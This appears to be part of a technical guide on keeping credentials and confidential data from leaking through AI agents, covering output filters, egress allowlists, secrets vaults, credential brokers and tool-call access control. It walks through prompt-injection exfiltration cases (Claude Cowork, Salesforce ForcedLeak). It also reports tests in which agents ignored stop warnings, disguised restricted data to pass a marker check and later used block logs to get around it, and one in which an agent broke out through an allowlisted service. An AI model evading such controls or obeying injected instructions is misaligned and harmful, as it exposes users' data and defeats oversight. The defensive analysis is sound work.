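The invented key `q7Zt2LxV9mKc4RbW` has 16 different characters, so each has a share of 1/16 and H is log₂ 16, or 4.0. In the confidential sentence "We plan to close the Leeds office in March", the highest-scoring words are "close" and "March", which have five different letters each and score only 2.3. No string of fewer than 12 characters can reach 3.5, so the scanner would ignore most English words. It would miss this sentence, even though leaking it may be far more damaging than leaking the key.

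This works only if the scanner scores each unbroken string separately. The whole sentence scores 3.9 as a single string, almost as much as the key, because it also uses many different characters. The formula also ignores character order, so the first 16 letters of the alphabet score 4.0. Harmless identifiers such as file fingerprints can also score highly, which causes many false alarms.

With exact matching, a company registers the values it wants to protect, such as its live API keys and customer account numbers, and the filter searches for them. The filter can store a hash of each value (a fingerprint computed from it) instead of the readable value. Long random values almost never match by accident, but a four-digit code will. The company also has to know every value in advance and update the list whenever one changes.

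Names and addresses have no fixed format, so filters often find them with trained entity recognisers, models that label parts of a text with categories such as person, place or phone number. AWS suggests training custom recognisers for types of data specific to an organisation. But even a perfect recogniser doesn't determine who is allowed to read what it finds. It labels a customer's address the same way whether the assistant is showing it to the support worker who asked for it or posting it in public.

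The remaining method is to plant a marker, like the canary string in Anthropic's Slack thread, in a file or record that nobody has a legitimate reason to send. If the string appears in outgoing text, something has almost certainly gone wrong. Its absence is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because the agent may have taken data from somewhere else.

### Measured error rates

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compares nine scanners on credentials exposed in web applications. SecretSifter did best overall, finding 77.8% of the credentials, and 13.7% of its alerts were false. Titus found only 20.6% of the credentials, and more than a fifth of its alerts were false. SecretFinder produced 1,402 false positives. The paper appears to come from SecretSifter's developers, so its ranking needs independent confirmation.

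Many of the false positives were fingerprints and constants that software frameworks generate. *Argus* (2025) also reports false positives from placeholders and readable strings that only resemble passwords. Its system treats a pattern match as evidence and uses a language model to judge whether the string is a real secret. This may remove many false alarms, but the check is slower and can also make mistakes.

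A scanner's miss rate also depends on the text around the secret. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) varied only the character immediately after a credential, and the scanner Gitleaks missed the credential for 8 of 16 characters that commonly appear there in real source code. Another scanner, TruffleHog, found 66.7% of credentials alone in a file, 82.8% of those in a realistic settings file and all of them when several shared a file. It found no AWS keys in isolation but found all of them when the matching secret was present. A single key leaked by an agent mid-sentence probably resembles the isolated case, where TruffleHog did worst.

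These figures all come from web applications and source files. They don't measure how often a filter misses a secret in an agent's messages, and they don't cover personal data or confidential prose.

### Why altered data gets through

A pattern matches specific characters, but the information a company wants to protect can be written in many different ways. If an agent encodes a key or splits it across several messages, the text no longer has the expected format or matches the registered value. If it writes "The Yorkshire site shuts this spring", it reveals most of the Leeds sentence while sharing only the word "the" with it. This can happen without an attacker, since agents routinely summarise and translate text.

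Keys are easier to protect than prose in one respect. An agent can encode a key but can't paraphrase it, because the recipient must be able to recover it exactly. A filter can undo common encodings before searching, but only those its developers thought to include. A second language model could check whether prose reveals something confidential, but it would need information about what the company considers confidential. It could also give the wrong answer, either by mistake or because an attacker influenced the text it read.

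Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* (2026) reports a test by the security lab Irregular that shows how easily exact matching can fail. Irregular planted a marker in a restricted file and searched every tool result for it before the model received the result. If the marker appeared, the software replaced the result with a notice asking the agent to stop. In 107 of 120 runs, the agents still obtained the restricted data in a form that no longer contained the marker. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in all 30 of their runs, Kimi K3.1 in 25 and GLM-5.3 in 22.

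The 89% miss rate doesn't apply directly to a company's output filter. Irregular deliberately chose capable agents with few safeguards, and nobody had told the agents that the file was off limits. The check also covered incoming tool results, whereas an output filter checks outgoing text. However, an exact match on outgoing text has the same weakness.

The marker worked better as an alarm. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5 each triggered about six warnings per run, so someone watching the alerts would have had several chances to step in. Irregular also tried ending each run at the first match and giving later agents a log of the tool calls that had ended earlier runs. Every model eventually used the log to get past the check. This makes it harder to decide how much to tell an agent about a block. The reasons Claude Code's auto mode gives for a block help an agent finish its task, but the same information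 can help an agent get around the control.

### Allowing only certain destinations

An egress control usually refuses every connection except those to an approved list of domains, called an allowlist, so it doesn't have to recognise the data being sent. An allowlist could have blocked the upload in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

But a domain name doesn't reliably identify who will receive the data. In two published cases, data sent to an approved domain still reached someone who shouldn't have had it.

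### Claude Cowork and the approved domain

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own. In early 2026, a proxy let that code connect only to domains on a list. The list included `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork needs Anthropic's service to work.

Two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed how data could leave through that domain. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, linked to the findings on 14 January. PromptArmor's own *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property records. The user then uploads a document from elsewhere, unaware that it contains hidden instructions, and asks Cowork to analyse the records. The agent follows the instructions and uploads a loan estimate to Anthropic's file-storage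 service. It uses the attacker's API key, which came with the document, so the file goes into the attacker's Anthropic account. The attacker can then ask Claude about the victim's finances.

Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a similar attack also worked on Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injections.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already described this route for Claude's code interpreter in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic first classed his report as a "model safety issue" and not a security vulnerability, then accepted that such reports were within the scope of its disclosure programme. The distinction matters because a more resistant model would make the attack less likely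 to succeed, but the proxy would still let the upload through whenever it did.

The proxy worked as designed when it recognised the destination as an approved domain and allowed the connection. Anthropic concluded that each allowlist entry should be understood as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent access to every function available at that domain. By putting its own service on the allowlist, Anthropic had allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

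### Checking whose credential travels

Many customers send requests to the same Anthropic domain, and the credential in each request determines whose account it affects. A check that compares only domains therefore can't distinguish an upload to the user's account from one to the attacker's.

The credential is normally inside the encrypted part of a web request, where a proxy that only forwards traffic can't read it. Anthropic added a proxy that intercepts and inspects requests to its service. It lets a request through only if it carries the token that Cowork issued to that virtual machine for the session, so a request with the attacker's key fails. If the agent uses the session's token, it acts as the user, and the attacker gains no access to the user's account. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf.

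Anthropic placed the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't have made this check. The attacker's key is valid, and the servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program. Only the virtual machine has the information needed to tell that the key came from somewhere else. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

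The fix works only if the credential determines who can read the data. It wouldn't stop the desktop assistant from posting a home address on a ticket, because the assistant would use the company's valid token and the customer could still read the comment. The fix also has to cover every shared service on the list. At the example company, the developers' agents need the code host, where an attacker can also open an account. If the company allows that domain without checking the token, it has the same gap that Cowork had.

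An approved service may also have wider network access than the agent. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent under evaluation in July broke into the one service on its allowlist and used that service's internet connection.

### Salesforce and the expired domain

Anthropic still controlled the approved domain in the Cowork case, but Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, had lost control of a domain that its agent platform, Agentforce, still trusted. The security company Noma found the flaw and called it ForcedLeak. A forum user reposted Noma's full report as *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025).

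Noma started with a web form that lets strangers register as potential customers, or leads. Salesforce stores their entries in the company's customer database. Noma put instructions in a field that accepts up to 42,000 characters. They had no effect until someone acting as an employee asked Agentforce to check the new lead and answer its questions. The agent also followed the hidden instructions, looked up other leads' email addresses and wrote them into an image URL at the end of its reply.

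Salesforce had a control for this. Its website sent the browser a Content Security Policy, which listed the domains from which the browser could load images. One of them was `my-salesforce-cms.com`, whose registration had expired. Noma bought it for $5 and set up a server there to log every request. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the email addresses to Noma. An O'Reilly article points out that this passed every security control as legitimate traffic to a trusted domain.

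Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. According to *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025), Salesforce regained control of the domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce presents the list as protection when a prompt injection has already succeeded.

Checking credentials wouldn't have helped, because a browser can request an image without any. The company had to maintain the list itself, by removing domains it no longer needed and making sure it still owned the rest. Wildcard entries, which allow every subdomain of a site, are a problem even on a carefully maintained list. The policy Noma published allowed all of `amazonaws.com`, which hosts material for many unrelated customers. PromptArmor's advice on Salesforce settings is to avoid wildcards for sites that host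 other people's content and to disallow images unless an agent needs them.

An output filter might have caught this attack, since email addresses are among the easiest personal data to recognise. Noma says in its report that controls such as detecting exfiltration and sanitising outputs would have prevented it. Noma has an interest in that conclusion because it sells security for AI agents, but the conclusion is plausible if the filter checked the reply before the browser loaded the image and the agent hadn't disguised the addresses.

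### The cost of blocking

An allowlist has to include every destination that legitimate work needs. Before Salesforce began enforcing its list, administrators had to add the domains their agents used or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. A newer product redacts all web addresses by default, and Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to add each external source, such as Google Docs, one at a time. Because teams keep adopting new services, the list needs continual updates, and an administrator who tires of updating it may add a wildcard.

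Some companies instead require a person to approve an agent's actions. In August 2025, Salesforce began requiring confirmation before its standard agents could add a comment to a case, cancel an order or reset a password. Salesforce warned in its *Security Advisories* that agents would ask for confirmation more often. That may be acceptable for the support staff's desktop assistant, but nobody is there to confirm the ticket bot's actions. Costello thought human approval was the only fix for ServiceNow's cooperating agents, but that it would also undercut the automation that made them useful.

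Redaction interrupts less than blocking because the rest of the message still goes through. But if a filter masks a tool-call argument, such as a delivery address, the tool may fail or store the placeholder in the customer's record as if it were real. Companies can also mask data before it reaches the model, which Salesforce's software supports. An injection then can't make the model reveal the original value, but the agent also can't use that value for legitimate work.

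Egress controls can also save time. Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default and lets the agent write freely within its workspace. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer needed approval for every step. Output filters don't save time in this way, because someone has to deal with each false alarm.

For these reasons, applying the same strictness to all data makes little sense. AWS recommends choosing between masking and blocking based on the data type. Blocking live keys at every exit should disrupt the example company's work very little, because very few replies or comments need to contain one. Keeping keys out of the model's context would also leave fewer for the filter to catch. Personal data is harder to filter, because customer support consists largely of sending it to the right people. The company could mask home addresses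 in comments that outsiders can read and still show them in full to the support worker who asked for them.

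## Secrets vaults and credential brokers

An agent can't leak a key it has never received. Two kinds of software help a company keep keys away from its agents. Vaults store the keys, and credential brokers attach them to requests that have already left the agent. With a good broker, an attacker who fools the agent can't steal the key, but can still get the agent to use its access for them.

### Where agents' keys are today

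Developers usually give an agent its keys the way they would for any script, in a configuration file or an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts). *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys unencrypted in environment variables. Programs that the agent starts normally inherit these variables, so an agent that can run shell commands can print them. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys, and any process on the machine could read a configuration file holding all of an agent's stored credentials.

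GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, published an often-cited count of exposed keys in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). Using its own detectors, it found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits made in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 unique secrets, and GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Some of the others may also work, because GitGuardian can't test every kind of key.

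The total also depends on how GitGuardian counts. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the previous edition's figure for 2024 as 23.8 million, but a 34% rise to 28.65 million implies only about 21.4 million. GitGuardian has probably since reprocessed its older data with a better filter for false positives. The count is still good evidence that exposed keys are plentiful. But public commits grew by 43% in 2025, faster than the secrets did, so secrets per commit fell slightly, and the higher total is not good evidence that developers are getting more careless.

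Developers often put keys in MCP configuration files because, as GitGuardian found, popular setup guides recommend it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers by the security company Astrix. In that analysis, 53% of the servers relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting an application limited access without giving it a password.

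GitGuardian reports that 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Among its customers, 28% of incidents began entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and the ticket tracker Jira. At the example company, a developer who pastes a database password into a ticket during an outage exposes it to every agent that reads the tracker.

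Logs are another way for credentials to reach the model. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. They ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake keys and found 520 that leaked credentials, of which they judged 83 malicious and 437 careless. Leftover debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the security issues in the careless skills. In an ordinary program, these messages appear on the developer's screen, but agent frameworks add them to the model's context, where an attacker can use prompt injection to request them.

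Users can also put a key straight into the context by pasting it into a prompt. Kenney and colleagues point out that the client may then copy it into the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages, all of which exist to keep and retrieve information. Deleting the original message doesn't delete those copies.

### A vault that hands over the key

The simplest vault gives a secret to any client authorised to request it. HashiCorp makes Vault, a product for storing secrets, and offers an MCP server through which a model can use it. *Vault MCP server* lists tools for reading, writing and deleting secrets. HashiCorp warns that the server may expose secrets to connected clients and models, and says not to use it with untrusted ones. The server is a beta feature for managing the vault in natural language, so its ability to read secrets is intentional.

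This design protects the key in storage. A thief who copies the vault's disk gets only encrypted data, and the company has a record of who fetched each key. But once the agent fetches the key, it is in the model's context as plain text and can leak through any channel an output filter has to cover. The vault's log doesn't reveal such a leak, because it shows only that a permitted agent read a permitted secret.

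HashiCorp's warning also assumes that the company can tell which clients to trust. An agent that reads customers' tickets may be trustworthy until one of the tickets contains a prompt injection. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists prompt injection among the threats but excludes vulnerabilities in the underlying AI model.

In a common variation, the client fetches the key from the vault at start-up and places it in an environment variable. This keeps the key out of the model's context at first, but an agent with a shell can still print it, so the vault changes where the key comes from without keeping it from the agent.

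### A vault that issues short-lived keys

A vault can instead create a temporary key for each task. The ticket bot might receive a token that lets it comment on one ticket for 15 minutes. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which a machine keeps the same credentials for as long as it exists, even when it has no task that needs them.

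The bot still has to prove its identity when it asks for its first token. If it does this with a permanent password that can obtain any other key, a thief needs only that password. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the bot's initial credential prove only which program is running, and that the vault issue authority to act after checking the user, the company's policy and the proposed call. In a data centre, the platform can confirm which program is running. Ganesan notes that such systems are poorly suited to developers' laptops, where coding agents often run.

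Expiry helps most when an attacker finds the token late. If the agent's token ends up in a log and someone reads the log the next day, the token no longer works. Expiry helps much less against an injection that sends the token out immediately, because a 15-minute lifetime is long enough for a script to copy a customer database. And if the agent can renew its token without limit, an attacker who controls the agent can keep getting new ones.

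A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, recommends short token lifetimes but doesn't enforce them, according to *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025). In the paper's example, a holiday-booking agent's token stays valid for hours, so someone who intercepts it can repeat a hotel reservation. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) adds that A2A tokens typically grant more access than the agent's work requires, which makes a stolen token more useful to an attacker.

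A temporary token is normally still a bearer token, unless the service ties it to a private key that the client keeps. The client signs each request with that key, and the service rejects the token if the signature doesn't match. In Ganesan's proposed design, the key sits in a security chip that won't release it, and a separate program asks the chip to sign, so an attacker who copies the token to another machine can't use it. Ganesan hasn't built a full version, so the claims about how it would have performed in past incidents are his own judgements.

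### A broker that uses the key for the agent

A broker removes the need to give the agent any working key. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype that runs as a separate program on the same machine as the agent. The agent reaches it through what look like ordinary MCP tools. If the ticket bot used CapSeal to post a comment, the request would pass through six stages:

1. Register. The bot's client opens a session. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so the broker doesn't have to believe the bot's own claim about its identity.
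2. Request a capability. The bot declares what it wants to do, names the secret that the action needs and specifies limits such as the host and path. It knows the secret's name but not its value.
3. Policy evaluation. The broker compares the request with the company's policy. It can grant the request, refuse it or require further approval. If it grants the request, the bot receives a handle, an identifier that works only in this session.
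4. Invoke. The bot sends the handle along with the comment. It also sends a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, which allow the broker to reject a recorded copy of an earlier request.
5. Mediated execution. The broker checks that the handle is still valid and that the bot hasn't exceeded its quota of calls. It then checks the request against the limits, adds the tracker's key and sends the request itself. Before returning the response, it removes any credentials it finds there.
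6. Audit. The broker records its decision in a log whose entries are cryptographically linked, so an auditor can detect later changes.

The limits in the capability determine how much of the key's power the agent can use. Suppose the tracker's key can read, edit and delete every ticket. If the capability allows only the POST method, which web services generally use to submit data, the bot can't send a DELETE request. Fixing the host prevents the broker from sending the key to an attacker's server. Allowing only the path for comments blocks other POST requests that the tracker accepts, such as one to create a user account. The capability can also include a schema that describes the fields the request body may contain. The schema might require a ticket number and some text, and reject an extra field that reassigns the ticket.

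The key keeps all its original permissions, but the broker won't use most of them. This is safer than giving the agent the same key and telling it to be careful. However, the schema checks only the structure of a request, so a comment containing a customer's home address would still pass.

CapSeal also rejects authorization headers supplied by the agent. The upload in the Claude Cowork attack used the attacker's API key, so a broker with this rule would have blocked it, provided the agent had no other route to Anthropic's service.

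For SSH, a protocol for running commands on another computer, the limits are stricter because one command can do a great deal of damage. The capability fixes the host, the user and the beginning of the command, and caps the number of arguments and the size of the output. The broker checks the remote computer's cryptographic identity, in case an attacker has redirected the connection, and runs the command itself. Jin and colleagues considered letting the agent request signatures made with the SSH key instead, but rejected this because the broker could not easily restrict what the agent used the key for.

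A broker's refusals can reveal its rules to an attacker who tries different requests. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), which proposes a similar component called a credential wallet, recommends using identical wording for all refusals to prevent this. The drawback is that a legitimate agent gets no help in correcting its mistake, whereas Claude Code's auto mode gives a reason when it refuses.

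### What CapSeal's experiment measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent direct access to the key. For both HTTP and SSH, they tested a legitimate request, an attempt to make the agent reveal its key, and an attempt to use the key outside its permitted scope.

| Outcome | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key leaked | 0% | 0% |
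| Unauthorised use, HTTP and SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests completed | 100% | 100% |

The HTTP leakage result supports the basic idea, but the size of the difference isn't very informative. The test used fixed prompts and scripted test programs, so the baselines' 100% doesn't show how often a model in ordinary use would reveal its key. The broker's 0% is what the design should produce, since the agent has no key to reveal. The test mainly checks that the software was built correctly and that the key didn't leak some other way, such as in a response.

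The SSH results can't show that CapSeal reduces leakage or unauthorised use, because every system, including the baselines, scored zero on both. CapSeal may well reduce misuse because its capabilities are narrow, but testing this would require attacks that sometimes succeed when the agent holds the key. The published 95% interval for the zeros runs up to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials per scenario, so a misuse rate of a few per cent could have gone unnoticed.

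The speed result is more convincing. CapSeal added 0.149 milliseconds to a median HTTP request time of 0.160 milliseconds, and 0.208 milliseconds to a median of 7.47 for SSH. These tests used servers on the local machine and excluded the model's response time. Maiti puts a typical model response at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so a user would not notice the delay from the broker. Waiting for a human to approve a request would take far longer, and consulting a policy service elsewhere on the network might too.

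### Corvic's test of its own product

Corvic AI sells a broker called Corvic Security Vault. Kenney and colleagues, who work for the company, tested it on 27 September 2026. Code running for an agent names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the broker adds the credential only to requests to that connector's configured address.

The researchers ran 16 probes and set the expected result of each in advance. The most important pair tested whether the credential reached only its intended destination. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code making it contained no credential. Three services that send back whatever they receive got no credential. Without the successful GitHub request, the other results could have come from a sandbox with no working connection. The researchers also searched the sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs commonly store credentials.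 They found no secrets, and all 16 probes passed.

The connector for FRED, an economic data service, didn't work, however. FRED expects its key in the web address, but someone had configured the connector to send it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues scored connector function separately from the 16 security probes, so this failure didn't count as either a security pass or a security failure. Nothing leaked, but the failure shows a practical risk of brokers. A developer frustrated by a broken connector may paste the key into the agent's code, which is what the broker was meant to prevent.

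Even if the probes had been a random sample of possible leaks, sixteen passes would still be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 17%. The researchers chose the probes, so even that bound doesn't apply. People who know a product well may write thorough tests, but they may also share its designers' blind spots, and the company has an interest in a good result. Kenney and colleagues are open about much of this. They didn't test redirects or a compromised destination, and they didn't verify how the product encrypts secrets or separates its customers. Tests by an independent team with permission to attack the product would provide much stronger evidence.

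They also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential sent to the wrong address | 20 | 4 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Connector with too many privileges | 20 | 15 |

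These scores are the researchers' opinions, not measurements. The scales are ordinal, meaning that 4 is worse than 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so a fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean that the vault halves the risk. The fall from 20 to 15 probably reflects only a single point on one scale, because on these scales 20 can only be 4 × 5 and 15 can only be 3 × 5. The ranking is still believable, partly because it isn't uniformly favourable to the product. The scores fall furthest for threats that involve taking a key and least for the one in which a connector has too much authority.

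### Disclosure and use

A broker stops the agent from disclosing a key, but an attacker can still use the key through the agent. Suppose a malicious ticket tells the desktop assistant to look up another customer's record and post it as a comment. The assistant asks the broker to query the database and then to post the comment. The assistant routinely makes both kinds of request, so the broker attaches the correct keys, and the attacker gets the record without knowing either key.

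| Design | What the agent receives | What an attacker can do with a copy of it | What an attacker can do through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault that hands over the key | A lasting key | Use it from anywhere until someone revokes it | Anything the key permits |
| Vault that issues short-lived keys | A temporary key | Use it from anywhere until it expires | Anything the temporary key permits |
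| Broker | A handle or connector name | Nothing outside the agent's session or sandbox | Anything the broker permits |

Ganesan describes two incidents that show how a broker can limit credential theft without preventing misuse of an agent's access. In the 2025 Nx attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting the AI tools installed there to search for them. If brokers had held those credentials, the packages would have found far fewer files worth stealing. In another 2025 case, an agent read a malicious issue posted in a public GitHub repository, then read its user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. The attacker didn't need to steal a token because the agent already had one that covered every repository the user could reach. A broker holding the same token with no tighter limits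 would have carried out the same requests.

This is the confused deputy problem again. The user at Tymshare overwrote the billing file without obtaining the compiler's right to do so. CapSeal takes the word "capability" from the same tradition as Hardy's remedy, but its agent requests its own capability, whereas Hardy's remedy required the user to supply it. A fooled agent can declare the same intent as an uncompromised one, and the policy may grant it the capability.

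Preventing disclosure is still very useful. An attacker who steals a key can sell it or use it from their own computer at any time, even a year later, whereas one who can only work through the agent has to keep fooling it. The broker also applies its quotas to each request and logs it. Stopping the agent ends the attacker's access. The company still has to deal with whatever the agent did before then, but it doesn't have to find out who has a copy of the key.

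Brokers also can't hide every secret. *The Attack and Defense Landscape* mentions credentials that agents find while working, such as one-time passwords in email. An agent that logs in to a website with such a code must read it. It must also read the identifiers that some MCP servers give the model, such as the one for a shopping basket. If the broker lets an agent create new API keys, the service will return each new key in its response. The broker has to recognise the key there, with the same pattern matching that output filters use, to keep it from the agent.

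### Rotation and revocation

Revoking a key makes it stop working, while rotating it means replacing it and revoking the old one. Companies often do neither, even after a leak. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Removing a key from a file is much easier than revoking or rotating it, but doesn't stop anyone who has already copied the key from using it. After developers removed hardcoded keys from the skills that Chen and colleagues had reported, the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

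The main obstacle to revoking a leaked key is that nobody knows what will break. GitGuardian analysed data from an attack that harvested secrets from 6,943 machines and found that each working secret appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine. A company that revokes such a key has to update every copy still in use, including those in build systems and other teams' projects. If it misses one, something stops working, so leaving the old key in place can seem safer.

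With a broker, the company can replace the key in one place without affecting the agents, because they refer to it by name. Short-lived keys reduce the work further because they expire automatically. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* recommends rotating credentials when something changes, such as a new deployment or an unusual pattern of use, rather than on a fixed schedule. It also advises companies to test revocation beforehand, because in an emergency it matters a great deal whether it takes minutes or hours.

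CapSeal's revoke operation cancels the agent's handle, not the underlying key. That is enough if the key never left the broker. If a copy has leaked, the thief can use it without the handle, so the company has to revoke the key at the service that issued it. A company moving to a broker should therefore rotate every key during the move, since the old values may still be in configuration files, chat messages and logs. Otherwise an agent that finds one can bypass the broker.

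### The broker as a target

Storing all the keys in one place gives attackers a single target. According to GitGuardian, its researchers found a bug in the way Smithery, a registry that also hosts MCP servers, built those servers. The bug exposed a token with excessive privileges, which an attacker could have used to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, reported unauthorised access to secrets stored for its Spaces service. Kenney and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the intruder took or used all of them.

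Spreading keys across many places doesn't by itself make them safer, because malware can search thousands of developers' machines automatically, as it did in the Nx attack. A broker gives a security team fewer places to defend, but a successful attack on it exposes more credentials. The broker also runs less varied code than an agent and doesn't take instructions from the text it handles, so an attacker probably needs a software flaw or a stolen administrator account rather than a ticket containing malicious instructions.

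The broker must also be properly separate from the agent. CapSeal assumes that no attacker has full administrative control of the machine, because one who did could read the keys from the broker's memory. Jin and colleagues suggest moving the broker's most sensitive work into a hardware-protected area of the processor. This would make the keys harder to copy, but a fooled agent could still send the broker permitted requests. Ganesan identifies a related weakness in his own design. A security chip can keep a key from leaving the machine, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature.

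A company can limit the damage by running several brokers, each with only the keys that one agent needs. Maiti proposes this for the healthcare fleet. Each agent would run in an isolated container with a small broker beside it in a separate container, so an attacker who took over the agent could reach the broker's interface but not the keys. Maiti's 90 days of results don't test this design, because the agents ran on virtual machines during that time, with their keys in ordinary files, including the exposed ones that the audit found. The company was still migrating to the system that included the brokers.

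Separate brokers cost more to run, and each needs its own policy. Separating them also does less to limit the damage from a break-in if they all hold copies of the same powerful token, as can happen when several clients share one account. If the ticket bot's broker holds a token that can only read tickets and post comments, an attacker who breaks into the broker can do only those things. With an administrator's token, the attacker gets control of the whole tracker, even if the broker had tightly limited what the bot could do.

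## Access control over tool calls

A broker can limit what an agent does with a key, but someone has to set the limits. The access-control layer stores these limits as rules and applies them to each tool call from outside the model. A given call gets the same result whether or not an attacker has fooled the model, so the protection depends heavily on the quality of the rules.

### Identity, permission and delegation

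Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually by checking a token. Authorisation determines whether that caller may do what it requests. People often confuse the two because one token can serve for both, but a correctly identified ticket bot may still not be authorised to read source code. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission at one step doesn't carry over to the next. An agent that may read a document isn't necessarily allowed to send it to anyone.

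Delegation means passing on part of one's authority. When a support worker asks the desktop assistant to post a comment, the assistant acts with some of the worker's permissions. A cautious company would give it only the overlap:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ client's permissions ∩ permissions granted for the task

A support worker may have the right to delete tickets, for instance, but the assistant can't delete them unless the company has given it that right too. The ticket bot has no user behind it, so the first term is whatever the company allows the bot's own account to do.

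Companies haven't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user. Anthropic expects a blend of the two. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a weaker token that lasts a single session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own access.

Agents can also delegate to other agents. Some tokens let the holder add restrictions but never remove them, so each delegation can only keep or reduce the authority granted. But these tokens don't limit the total. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others, each of which may buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. The same thing can happen with a single agent if a purchase times out and the agent tries again. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record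 of what they may still buy, and each must reserve the item before buying it.

### One policy, two calls

An access-control decision can depend on six things:

decision = f(user, client, tool, arguments, resource, context)

The access check allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person. The arguments are what the model wrote, and the resource is the actual ticket, file or account they refer to. Context is anything else that might matter, such as the time, earlier calls and the remaining quota.

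Suppose the example company wants its ticket bot to read tickets and comment on them. The bot may also consult the company's public repositories, where the documentation is, but not its private ones. The policy could look like this:

| Tool | Condition on the resource | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | The ticket is in the support queue | Allow |
| `add_comment` | The ticket is in the support queue | Allow |
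| `read_file` | The repository is public | Allow |
| `read_file` | The repository is private | Refuse |
| Anything else | None | Refuse |

The bot calls `add_comment` with ticket number 4182 and a sentence about renewal dates. The access-control layer identifies the bot from its token and finds the rule for `add_comment`. It then looks up the ticket's queue in the ticket tracker. The ticket is in the support queue, so the layer allows the call.

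Next, the bot calls `read_file` for a file in the repository `billing-service`. The bot has permission to use this tool, but access also depends on the repository, so the layer checks with the code host whether it is public. The repository is private, so the layer refuses the call and returns an error. It would do this whether the bot was diagnosing a customer's bug or following an instruction in a ticket to fetch the file.

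The access control layer has to get the repository's status from the code host, because a model misled by an injected prompt could report a private repository as public. The status or the target might also change between the check and the action. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the target before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks that the operation reaches the same object when it runs.

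The explicit refusal for private repositories protects against a later mistake. The last row already refuses everything that no other rule allows, but an administrator might later add a broad rule letting the bot read all the company's repositories. The explicit refusal would still block the private ones, provided the software gives refusals priority.

Sometimes the bot will need private code to answer a legitimate ticket, and this policy will stop it. That needn't end the task. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task requires, should influence which plan an agent chooses in the first place. If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs and G is what the agent already has, the agent should look for an adequate plan with

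A(π) ⊆ G

Here the bot could assign the ticket to a developer. It should ask for wider access only when no adequate plan fits within G.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

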